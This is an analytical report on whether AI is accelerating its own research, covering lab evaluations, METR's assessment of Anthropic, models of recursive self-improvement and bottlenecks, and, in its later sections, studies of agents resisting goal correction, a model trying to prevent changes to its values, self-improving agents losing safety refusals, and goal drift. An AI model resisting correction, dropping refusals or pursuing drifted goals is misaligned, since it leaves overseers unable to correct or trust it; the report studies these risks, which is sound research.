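OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lists AI self-improvement as one of three categories of dangerous ability the company tracks. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches the High level if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI then has to strengthen its safeguards.

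OpenAI used five tests to assess the models. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, reproduces its descriptions of them:

| Test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find out from code and logs why a real OpenAI experiment failed |
| KernelGen 1P | Write a kernel for an OpenAI chip that runs faster than a reference version and gives the same output |
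| NanoGPT | Cut the time needed to train a small language model to a set accuracy |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve an already trained model at a given task, within a fixed budget |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Train a model on data from a machine-learning competition and make predictions for new examples |

OpenAI classes the first two as initial-stage tests and the other three as secondary-stage tests. In most of the five tests, as in the speed-up job, the model receives a goal and a clear way to measure success. None of them requires the model to decide which question is worth asking.

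In the NanoGPT test, Astra cut the training time by 42.87% on average and Sol by 14.59%, according to therandomarchivist. Astra therefore made training about 1.75 times as fast, and Sol about 1.17 times.

These percentages depend on how much waste the original script contained. Agents gained far less in METR's NanoGPT test, where volunteers had already made the easy improvements. OpenAI's test also used short experiments on an Nvidia H100 chip. A trick that saves time there may not help in a training run that uses thousands of chips for months.

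The two models scored almost the same on OpenAI's version of a general capability index, which combines many benchmarks, so Astra may have become better at this kind of engineering without being much more capable overall. thezvi thinks the five tests are too few to give a good picture by themselves, but good enough alongside OpenAI's experience of using the model. That seems fair, because the threshold is about how much a model helps researchers, and tests of separate tasks give only indirect evidence of that.

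### When other researchers judge the results

The AI Scientist, a system that Sakana AI developed with university researchers, attempts every stage of a small research project. It proposes an idea, writes and runs the code, interprets the results and writes a paper. In 2025, with the organisers' permission, the team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. One received reviewer scores high enough for acceptance. That paper reported that a method meant to help neural networks generalise had not worked. The team then withdrew it, as planned.

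The AI Scientist produced the first widely reported fully AI-written paper to meet the standard of a peer-reviewed workshop at a major machine-learning conference. But that standard was low. The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, so about two of three ordinary papers would get in. Only one of the AI Scientist's three was accepted, even though people had picked them as the most promising from a larger number. The acceptance shows that the system could produce a complete and plausible piece of research, but it is very weak evidence of whether the research was worth doing.

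In July 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reported a more demanding test. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers for NeurIPS, another leading conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. Repeating one of the cases with GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome.

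The original authors were good judges because they knew the questions better than almost anyone, but they may have favoured their own approach. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, and both companies have since released stronger models. Still, the result matches the other evidence about where agents are weak. The agents could build and run the experiments, but experts did not accept their interpretation of the results.

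### Chips and data centres

AI also helps improve the machines that models train on. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that searches for better programs. An engineer gives it a working program and a second program that scores alternatives. Google's Gemini models propose edits, AlphaEvolve runs and scores each new version, and the best versions go into later prompts as examples to build on. The search resembles the Darwin Gödel Machine's, but AlphaEvolve improves other programs rather than its own code.

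Google used AlphaEvolve on several parts of its own infrastructure. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovered on average 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide. It also found a better way to divide up a large calculation in a kernel used to train Gemini, which made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's overall training time by 1%. The kernel must therefore have taken up only about 5% of the training time. The rest of the training run limited the overall gain, just as an engineer's other work limits how much she gains from faster coding.

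AlphaEvolve rewrote part of an arithmetic circuit to use fewer bits. Google's engineers checked that the circuit still worked correctly and planned to use the change in a later version of its AI chip, the TPU.

Gemini therefore helped, in a small way, to train its successors and design their hardware as early as 2025. These problems suited AlphaEvolve because a program could score every proposal. People chose the problems, wrote the scoring programs and checked the circuit before it was manufactured. A mistake in a chip is much harder to undo than one in the engineer's script, because nobody can edit a chip after it is made.

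OpenAI's KernelGen 1P test covers similar work, but on the company's own chip. Presumably, far less public code exists for that chip than for Nvidia's chips, so a model can rely less on examples it saw in training.

### Anthropic's twofold test

None of these measures shows how much faster models are improving. Anthropic sets a threshold for this in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous abilities. Cotra (2026) describes the threshold's two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic must observe, or expect, progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

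In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI. In May, METR (2026) had concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusions about automated research. METR objected to the size and framing of a staff survey, and noted that AI could speed up research a great deal before fully automating it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

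That review came out of a much larger investigation. METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic from August to October, interviewing about 15 people and studying internal data on benchmarks and computing. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them. Their main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. Since October 2025, the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

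This estimate depends on how one analyses the data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that other analysis choices give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gives 1.4. METR suggests the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. thezvi raises a third possibility, that Anthropic used to trail OpenAI on the index and has partly been catching up. In that case, some of the acceleration would end once it drew level.

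According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warns that the index covers easily verified tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement. METR adds that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive.

The figure has also risen as newer models were included. Anthropic estimated the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and at about 1.7 times in a later card for Haiku 5.5, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's estimate includes models that Anthropic uses internally but has not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these, which finished training between July and October. The first of them scored 62.8% on Anthropic's test of how well a model can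 substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. People who judge progress only by released models may therefore miss part of the acceleration.

The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than its speed. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but couldn't account for how long it has lasted. METR's best guess is that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. By a simple calculation, 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 means that AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level, which is less than double. So whether Anthropic meets its own test could depend on how strictly one reads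 "attributable to AI".

Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which states that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to verify, but argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would help others go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and noted its finding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Anthropic staff told METR that AI mainly speeds up research by assisting people, although METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

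Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, argues that doubled progress implies a far larger boost to the researchers themselves. Models improve through better methods and through more training compute. If each used to supply half of the growth, and compute keeps growing as before, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total (0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2). Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In the simple model that Cotra uses, labour and experiments matter equally:

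rate of new methods = √(labour × computing for experiments)

Without extra computing, a company needs four times the labour to double the rate at which its methods improve, and nine times to triple it. Cotra estimates that the rate must double or triple, so the company would need four to nine times the labour. She then raises this to about ten times, because researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas sooner.

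Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure in informal Slack polls in October, estimating on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. But METR treats these polls as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company. The calculation also depends on using a square root, which is an exponent of 0.5. If labour mattered more than computing and the exponent were 0.7, tripling the rate of new methods would take less than five times the labour.

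On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in an amended prospectus for its share sale that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it has observed in current ones. In the system card for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, published the day before the prospectus, Anthropic put that model below the threshold but called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the company's research is heading. Anthropic has therefore revised its August finding, but it hasn't claimed that any released model has doubled its pace.

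## Whether AI self-improvement can feed on itself

METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before. This might be a one-time speedup, like the one a laboratory gets from a better microscope, after which research continues at the new speed. It might also be the start of a process in which each improvement in AI speeds up the next.

I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, argued in 1965 that machine self-improvement could feed on itself. If a machine could outdo people at every intellectual task, it could also outdo them at designing machines, and so could design a better one. "There would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion,'" he wrote, as quoted in *When AI Builds AI* by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET notes that some observers see the start of this process in today's AI-assisted research, while others think that research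 is more like the switch from paper to spreadsheets.

"Unquestionably" was too strong, because the argument depends on four claims: that AI can do AI research, that more research produces better AI, that the returns to research don't fall too fast, and that nothing outside software holds progress back. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that machines could design better machines without causing an explosion if new ideas became hard enough to find.

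More research clearly produces better AI. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better methods cut the time needed to train a model as good as 2019's GPT-2 by a factor of about 700 in seven years. It is less clear that AI can do all of the research. Anthropic compared Claude with human researchers at making research decisions, and Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. But Chen and colleagues distinguish checking whether a research direction succeeded from choosing what deserves to be evaluated, and better verification helps only with the checking.

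People also mean different things by "explosion". Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capabilities that become infinite in a finite time. They mostly study "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as staff or training compute. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use "explosion" for any AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that they wrote in a personal capacity.

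### Diminishing returns

Suppose AI does all the research at a company with a fixed stock of chips, and let capability mean how much research the AI gets done on those chips in a day. Let r be the number of times capability doubles each time the total amount of research ever done doubles:

capability ∝ (cumulative research)ʳ

To double capability, the company must multiply its cumulative research by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But the AI now works twice as fast, which halves the time. Each doubling therefore takes

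2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. If r is 0.7, each doubling needs 2.7 times as much research and takes 1.35 times as long. If r is 1.4, it needs only 1.64 times as much research and takes 0.82 times as long. If the first doubling takes six months, the next four go as follows:

| Doubling | Months if r = 0.7 | Months if r = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2nd | 8.1 | 4.9 |
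| 3rd | 10.9 | 4.0 |
| 4th | 14.6 | 3.3 |
| 5th | 19.7 | 2.7 |

If r is 0.7, capability keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is 1.4, infinitely many doublings would take only about 33 months in total. The first ten take 29 months, so all the rest would have to fit into the remaining four or five. No real system could do that, so one of the assumptions must fail first. Until then, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

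The assumptions are demanding: that people contribute nothing AI can't replace, that r stays the same as the easy ideas run out, that neither chips nor data limit the research, and that an AI workforce can divide up the work without duplicating it.

Nobody can yet observe research done entirely by AI, so economists estimate r from past research by people. They divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency (how little computing a model needs to reach a given level of performance) by the growth rate of research effort. If both triple every year, r is 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) concludes that efficiency has probably grown faster than research effort, which would put r above 1. Chan and colleagues rely on work by Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates of r for three subfields of AI range from 1.2 to 1.9.

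Those numbers make Ho and Whitfill seem much more confident than they are. Their 2025 article, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, attributes experts' disagreement to flawed data and models. For language models, they used the number of published papers as a stand-in for the number of researchers, which leaves out ideas that come from other parts of AI. Their full range of estimates runs from below 1 to above 1.

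The measure of progress matters just as much. Cunningham and colleagues list several published estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, and assume that research effort triples each year. Dividing one growth rate by the other gives very different values of r:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times (first phase of training, small models) | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times (first phase of training, largest models) | 0.8 |
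| 3 times (first phase of training) | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times (all of training) | 1.1 |
| 10 times (all of training) | 2.1 |

These values imply anything from a rapid fade to an acceleration faster than in the r = 1.4 example, so the historical data aren't enough to settle the question.

How far r exceeds 1 matters a great deal. Chan and colleagues calculate that, if r stayed within Ho and Whitfill's range and no bottleneck appeared, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. In the simple model, the pace rises tenfold once capability has grown by a factor of 10^(r/(r − 1)), which is about 130 if r is 1.9 but a million if r is 1.2. The 700-fold gain in training GPT-2-level models makes a factor of 130 look attainable, but progress would be much more likely to hit a limit before reaching a factor of a million.

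### How strong the feedback is now

The simple model applies only once AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the feedback today, when people still do much of it. They multiply three quantities and ask whether the result exceeds 1:

(return to research) × (effect of efficiency on capability) × (effect of capability on research effort) > 1

They take the return to research, r, to be about 1 and measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Judging by past models, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. The feedback would then sustain itself if each extra point raised research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic's research would have to become at least 15% more productive when it switched from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8.

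The actual figure appears to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later estimated a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% per point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4). At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by about half, but effort would have to double to sustain an acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" for this, though it seems to be strengthening.

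They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and its result could be too high or too low. The fourfold estimate is probably too high, and a gain on the tasks people do raises total research effort by less, because research also needs computing power. But 9% is an average over more than a year in which the models' usefulness rose steeply, so the gain per point may be larger for the latest models. In Anthropic's October polls, staff estimated their gain at about 12 times, three times the earlier figure. If the index had risen by seven points or fewer in between, that would be more than 15% per point. The polls are very weak evidence, but they show that the answer could change quickly.

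The conclusion depends as much on r being close to 1 as on how useful the models are. If r were 1.9, the top of Ho and Whitfill's range, the threshold would fall to about 8% per point, below the 9% that Cunningham and colleagues calculated.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the same condition as a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. This number measures the strength of the feedback relative to the rate at which further progress gets harder. Suppose a company finds a way to make its research 10% more productive. If the reproduction number is 0.5, this gain leads to a further 5% in the next development cycle, then 2.5%, and the total approaches 20%. If the number is 1.1, the further gains are 11%, then 12.1%, and they keep growing.

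AI can therefore speed up research a great deal without setting off an explosion, since a reproduction number of 0.5 doubles the value of every improvement. The number can also pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled fits a number above or below 1, especially since the company keeps adding staff and chips.

### Bottlenecks

The parts of an engineer's job that AI doesn't speed up limit how much she gains from faster coding, and the same holds for research as a whole. If AI made 80% of the work instantaneous but couldn't speed up the other 20%, research would run five times as fast, and no further improvement in the AI could make it faster. If AI does the 80% only s times as fast, then

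speed-up = 1 / (0.2 + 0.8/s)

With s at 10, the speed-up is 3.6, and with s at a million it is still just under 5.

At a fivefold speed-up, a year's progress would take about ten weeks. If an AI could take over three-quarters of the remaining 20% of the work, the limit would rise to twentyfold. Researchers can also redesign projects around whatever is slow, for instance by analysing small tests much more thoroughly before they commit to a long one. The bottleneck argument is therefore strongest where AI remains unable to do a task for a long time and the task has no substitute.

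*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), by the economists Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, models an economy in which several areas of research make each other more productive and higher output pays for more research. Chan and colleagues conclude from it that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion, even if some tasks are hard to automate. They add that nobody has data on which tasks these will be or how much they would slow progress.

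Cunningham and colleagues think AI is likely to progress in "growth spurts", because it is better at improving some parts of training than others. For example, if a kernel already runs at 50% of the chip's maximum efficiency, agents can at most double its speed. After that, the parts they haven't improved limit the speed of training, and the acceleration stops unless AI also becomes good at improving those parts.

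#### Computing power

A shortage of computing power is probably the most serious objection to the idea that AI self-improvement can feed on itself. Researchers have to try a new training method to find out whether it works, and in 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's research computing went on experiments and other work outside the final training runs. Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one leading company's chips could run the equivalent of at least several million top researchers, compared with the thousands these companies now employ. If the computing available for experiments stayed the same, each AI researcher would have roughly a thousandth of what a human researcher has now. Running the AI researchers would also take up chips that could otherwise be used for experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing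 used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

The outcome depends on whether useful experiments can stay small. If the engineer's team can learn from a small model whether lower precision will work in a large one, a fixed stock of chips can support a very large number of tests. If every test has to grow along with the company's biggest models, the same chips can't support that many, and the limited data suggest that a software-only explosion would then be impossible. Chan and colleagues think the evidence is mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about the largest models, but researchers already extrapolate successfully from very small experiments, and AI might find better ways to extrapolate.

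Computing could also limit how much better methods help. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with the formula

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it from 100 to 200 adds nothing. Past progress fits this pattern to some extent, because better methods have helped large models more than small ones. One possible reply is that researchers looked for methods suited to large models because they expected to have more chips each year. With a fixed supply, they might have found others.

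Cunningham and colleagues describe a long-run economic loop in which better AI raises revenue, companies spend that revenue on more chips, and the added computing power improves AI. The loop is slow because companies have to build factories and data centres, and local opposition can interrupt it. Opponents helped to stop at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

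#### Time and data

Some experiments take a long time however many chips or researchers are available. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and a team that wants to know whether a small numerical error builds up over a full training run may have to complete one. Companies can avoid some of the wait by training an existing model further instead of starting again, or by using more efficient methods to shorten the runs. Chan and colleagues find no direct evidence of how far either approach can go.

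Data might also run short. Models learn from internet text, which is on course to grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. People may also struggle to produce useful examples for a system that is better than they are. In mathematics and coding, models can instead practise on tasks that a program can check, as Absolute Zero did. AI research suits this approach fairly well because agents can often test a change and measure the result, whereas in biology they may have to wait for cells to grow.

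### Faster progress at what

Cunningham and colleagues also separate the narrow abilities that help AI improve algorithms from the broad abilities useful in the rest of the economy. The feedback requires only the narrow ones. AI could therefore keep getting better at making AI more efficient while improving much more slowly at running a hospital or negotiating a contract. They expect progress to speed up in tasks that are easy to check, such as software and mathematics, before it speeds up more broadly.

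In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) goes further and argues that automated AI research wouldn't quickly produce a system that is superhuman at everything. He thinks a system needs a source of problems to get good at solving them, and that the only such source is long and costly contact with the real world. Automated researchers in a data centre would lack that contact, however fast they worked.

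This argument is strong for skills that depend on slow feedback, but weaker for AI in general. These systems already work for many companies and can learn from those jobs. Cunningham and colleagues also raise the possibility that a narrow system could discover how to learn from far fewer examples, and so need less real-world contact. Even if acceleration were limited to tasks with quick, clear feedback, it could still be dangerous, because breaking into computer systems is one of those tasks.

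### Forecasts of automated AI research

Chan and colleagues published their paper on 28 September 2026, two weeks after the latest version of Cunningham and colleagues' paper. The two papers' conclusions are closer than their tone suggests. Chan and colleagues accept, citing Cunningham and colleagues, that productivity gains have not reached the level needed for an explosion, but add that newer systems are probably approaching that level. They also put more weight on what would happen after full automation, when the higher estimates of r would matter most, and they think governments should prepare before the evidence is conclusive.

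Chan and colleagues report that, by some tentative extrapolations, AI will be able to complete research projects that take people months by mid-2028. METR's chart would support an even earlier date. If the best models now succeed half the time at tasks that take a person a working week, the length of those tasks has to double about 3.7 times to reach three months. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that would happen around the end of 2027.

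The best reason to expect a later date is Naam's finding that agents' 80% horizon in OpenAI's own research was about 33 times shorter than METR's chart implied. That gap is about five doublings. It would add 18 months and move the date to mid-2029 if the horizon in real work grows as fast as the one on the chart, but Naam doubts that it does.

In a study that METR published in August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, gave 8%. Both forecasts look low given METR's more recent estimate for Anthropic, though that estimate covers only one company.

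In May 2026, Clark estimated a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor without people. As a co-founder of Anthropic, he has inside knowledge, but he also has a stake in people's expectations of how powerful its models will become. Even if such a system is built, it need not cause an explosion. If r were 0.7, each doubling of AI's abilities would take a third longer than the one before, even if AI designed every new generation without human help.

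## Whether goals and safeguards survive when a system changes itself

If the speed-up agent passes every safety test its developers give it and then rewrites its own scaffold, those tests cover only the old version. The new version is safe only if the rewrite left the old safeguards intact, and without new tests nobody knows whether it did. Some theorists have argued that a capable agent would handle part of this problem itself, because it would have a reason to keep its goals.

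### The case for goal preservation

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system will tend to protect its goals, because it is more likely to achieve a goal if its future versions still pursue it. For example, an agent that has to cut training time this week would do badly at that goal if it changed itself today into an agent that writes poetry.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalised this argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that it holds only if the agent foresees how changing itself would alter its later behaviour and judges the result by its current goal. They call such an agent realistic. A hedonistic agent judges each future moment by whatever goal it will have then. An ignorant agent judges by its current goal but assumes that changing itself won't affect how it acts later.

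Let the speed-up agent's score be the share of the running time that it removes, so that going from 300 seconds to 120 earns 0.6. The agent discovers a command that would replace this goal with one that awards a score of 1 whatever happens. After the switch it would have no reason to edit the script, which would still take 300 seconds. The three agents would value the two options as follows:

| Type of agent | Keep the goal | Switch the goal |
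|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Ignorant | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Realistic | 0.6 | 0 |

The hedonistic agent switches goals, the realistic agent doesn't, and the ignorant agent might switch by accident because it is indifferent. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts out choosing the best actions for its goal, every version it turns itself into will also choose the best actions for that original goal, even if it can rewrite itself in any way at any time. The agent can still make useful changes, such as making its code run faster. But the proof covers only changes to the agent itself, so a realistic agent could keep its goal and still tamper with the timer.

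Goal preservation is also a problem for the engineer if she gave the agent the wrong goal. Suppose she forgot to mention memory use, and an agent with the corrected goal would cut the running time by only 0.5. Measured by the agent's current goal, the correction loses 0.1, so Everitt and colleagues expect a realistic agent to resist it. Researchers call an agent's readiness to accept correction "corrigibility". An agent designed to learn its goal gradually from people has a similar problem, because it would achieve its current goal better if it stopped learning.

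It is unclear how much of this applies to a language model, which has no line of code that specifies its goal and was not built to compare expected scores across possible futures. However, in a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus sometimes tried to prevent changes to its values, although no prompt had told it to. This shows that training can produce something like goal preservation, but not how common it is.

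### Trusting a successor

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied agents that require proof before they act. They asked when such an agent could "tile", that is, build similar or slightly better versions of itself that do the same in turn. According to LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, the difficulty is how the first agent can trust that later generations will keep goals like its own.

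Suppose agent A takes an action only if it can prove from its axioms that the action is safe. A plans to build agent B, which follows the same rule with the same axioms. B will face situations that A can't foresee, so A can't check B's actions one at a time. A instead needs a general principle that any action these axioms prove safe is in fact safe. This principle seems modest, since A already relies on the same axioms.

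Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, rules it out. A consistent system of this kind can prove "if this system can prove P, then P is true" only for statements P that it can already prove. If A could prove this for every claim that an action is safe, it could also prove that every action is safe, even deleting the training data, and its proofs would be worthless. A therefore can't give B blanket approval, even though B reasons exactly as A does.

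A can get around this by using stronger axioms than B, including the assumption that B's axioms are sound. But B must then give its own successor even weaker axioms. An agent that starts with ten such layers can approve ten generations, but each can prove less than the one before.

Löb's theorem matters much less for trained models, which don't act on proofs. Systems like the Darwin Gödel Machine rely on tests instead. The theorem limits only what an agent could prove about a successor, so it doesn't stop anyone from building a safe one by testing. But an agent that checks its successor by its own standards may miss a fault that both share. An outside test helps, but only with what it measures, and a coding benchmark doesn't measure whether an agent still refuses to write malware.

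### Losing refusals

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents become less safe as they improve themselves by changing their memory, workflow, weights or tools. They call the harmful side effects "misevolution".

In the memory experiment, an agent running Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and summarised what it had learned. The researchers then gave it 160 requests for malicious code, with and without those summaries in its prompt. In the workflow experiment, the program AFlow spent 20 rounds rearranging the steps another model, Qwen2.5-72B, used to solve ordinary coding exercises. The finished workflow generated three answers and combined them. As a partial fix, the researchers later instructed the first system to treat its memories as reference only, and the second to consider safety when it combined answers.

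| Response to malicious requests | Before | After | After, with the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: attack succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: attack succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The memory result is more striking because the agent refused 159 of the 160 requests before it had any memory and only 87 afterwards. The memory contained summaries of lessons about fixing software and nothing about malware. However, the baseline had no memory text, so any long passage about coding might have had the same effect. The second system was already unsafe. Its new workflow made it less safe because the step that combined answers favoured detailed ones, and working attacks are more detailed than harmless imitations.

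To study changes to the weights, Shao and colleagues tested several existing systems, including the Absolute Zero models, which had trained on programming exercises they generated themselves. All of them gave fewer safe responses after training. When the researchers repeated the training and tested the models every ten steps, safety declined gradually over 200 steps. A short round of safety training raised one model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. Some of these models started as base models, which developers have usually not yet trained to refuse anything, so their decline is weaker evidence that safeguards erode. SEAgent, which practises using a computer, is a clearer case because it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites before its self-training but no longer did either afterwards.

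The tool experiments found that models often handled security risks poorly, but not that they got worse at it. Eight models each wrote a tool for a harmless job and were then given a similar job with a security risk, such as unpacking an archive that contained a malicious file path. On average, they handled the second job unsafely in 65.5% of cases. When the researchers hid malicious code in popular software projects, the most cautious of six models refused to turn the projects into tools only 7.3% of the time. Telling that model to check for safety first raised its refusal rate to 69%, so the low rate was largely due to the lack of that instruction.

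### Losing the assigned goal

An agent can keep refusing everything it refused before and still stop doing the job it was given. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured this "goal drift" in a simulated investment fund. The agent's standing instructions told it either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, it received news articles and emails that favoured the other aim, though none ordered it to change. The drift score compares these runs with runs that lacked such messages. If the agent normally puts 80% of its available money into investments that suit its goal, but only 60% under pressure, its score is 0.2.

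All four models drifted from their assigned goals. With a plain statement of the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to minimise emissions. Adding that this was the agent's "one and only goal" nearly eliminated the drift. The addition worked less well when the agent first had to pursue profit for a while, as a step towards cutting emissions, and then switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never made a wrong purchase in 240 runs, although in the hardest runs it was slightly slow to sell what it already held.

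The drift probably happens because models copy the pattern of their own earlier actions. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with one token repeated for the same length, most drift scores were much lower, so distance from the original instruction wasn't the main problem. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's replies with nonsense, drift grew with the number of nonsense replies. Most of the correlations in this second test were not statistically significant, and the researchers treat the result as suggestive.

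Newer models drift little under the same pressure, but they can still pick up goal drift from another agent. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the profit version with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several others, and found almost no drift over 30 quarters. They then had each model take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift, while others identified the right goal but pursued it badly. After a longer history with a change of goal in the middle, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten quarters. The rest mostly invested new money correctly but failed to sell the old holdings.

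All the models in the main takeover test continued a single GPT-4o mini run, so a different history might have had a stronger or weaker effect on them. A second simulation, in which agents ranked emergency-room patients, suggested that the effect depends heavily on the setting. The result still matters for agents that build or replace one another, because a stronger agent that takes over the speed-up job and reads its predecessor's log may continue mistakes it would have avoided on a fresh start.

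Menon and colleagues also changed the goal in the standing instructions from profits to emissions partway through a run. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximising profits, while the Claude version that reasons at length before answering usually switched. The researchers couldn't tell whether the first two had missed the edit or disregarded it. To an operator trying to correct an agent, either would look like the resistance that Everitt and colleagues predicted, although copying old behaviour is a simpler explanation here than protecting a goal. Menon and colleagues warn that agents that resist drift better may also be harder to correct.

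### Acquiring a new goal

There is much less evidence that an agent that loses its assigned goal acquires a lasting new one. The closest evidence in these experiments comes from asking the trading agents, at the end of a run, what goal they were following. After the switch back to emissions, with added pressure, GPT-4o mini named a goal that conflicted with its instructions in a large majority of runs, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. But the models' weights had not changed, so erasing the history would have returned GPT-4o mini to its state before the run.

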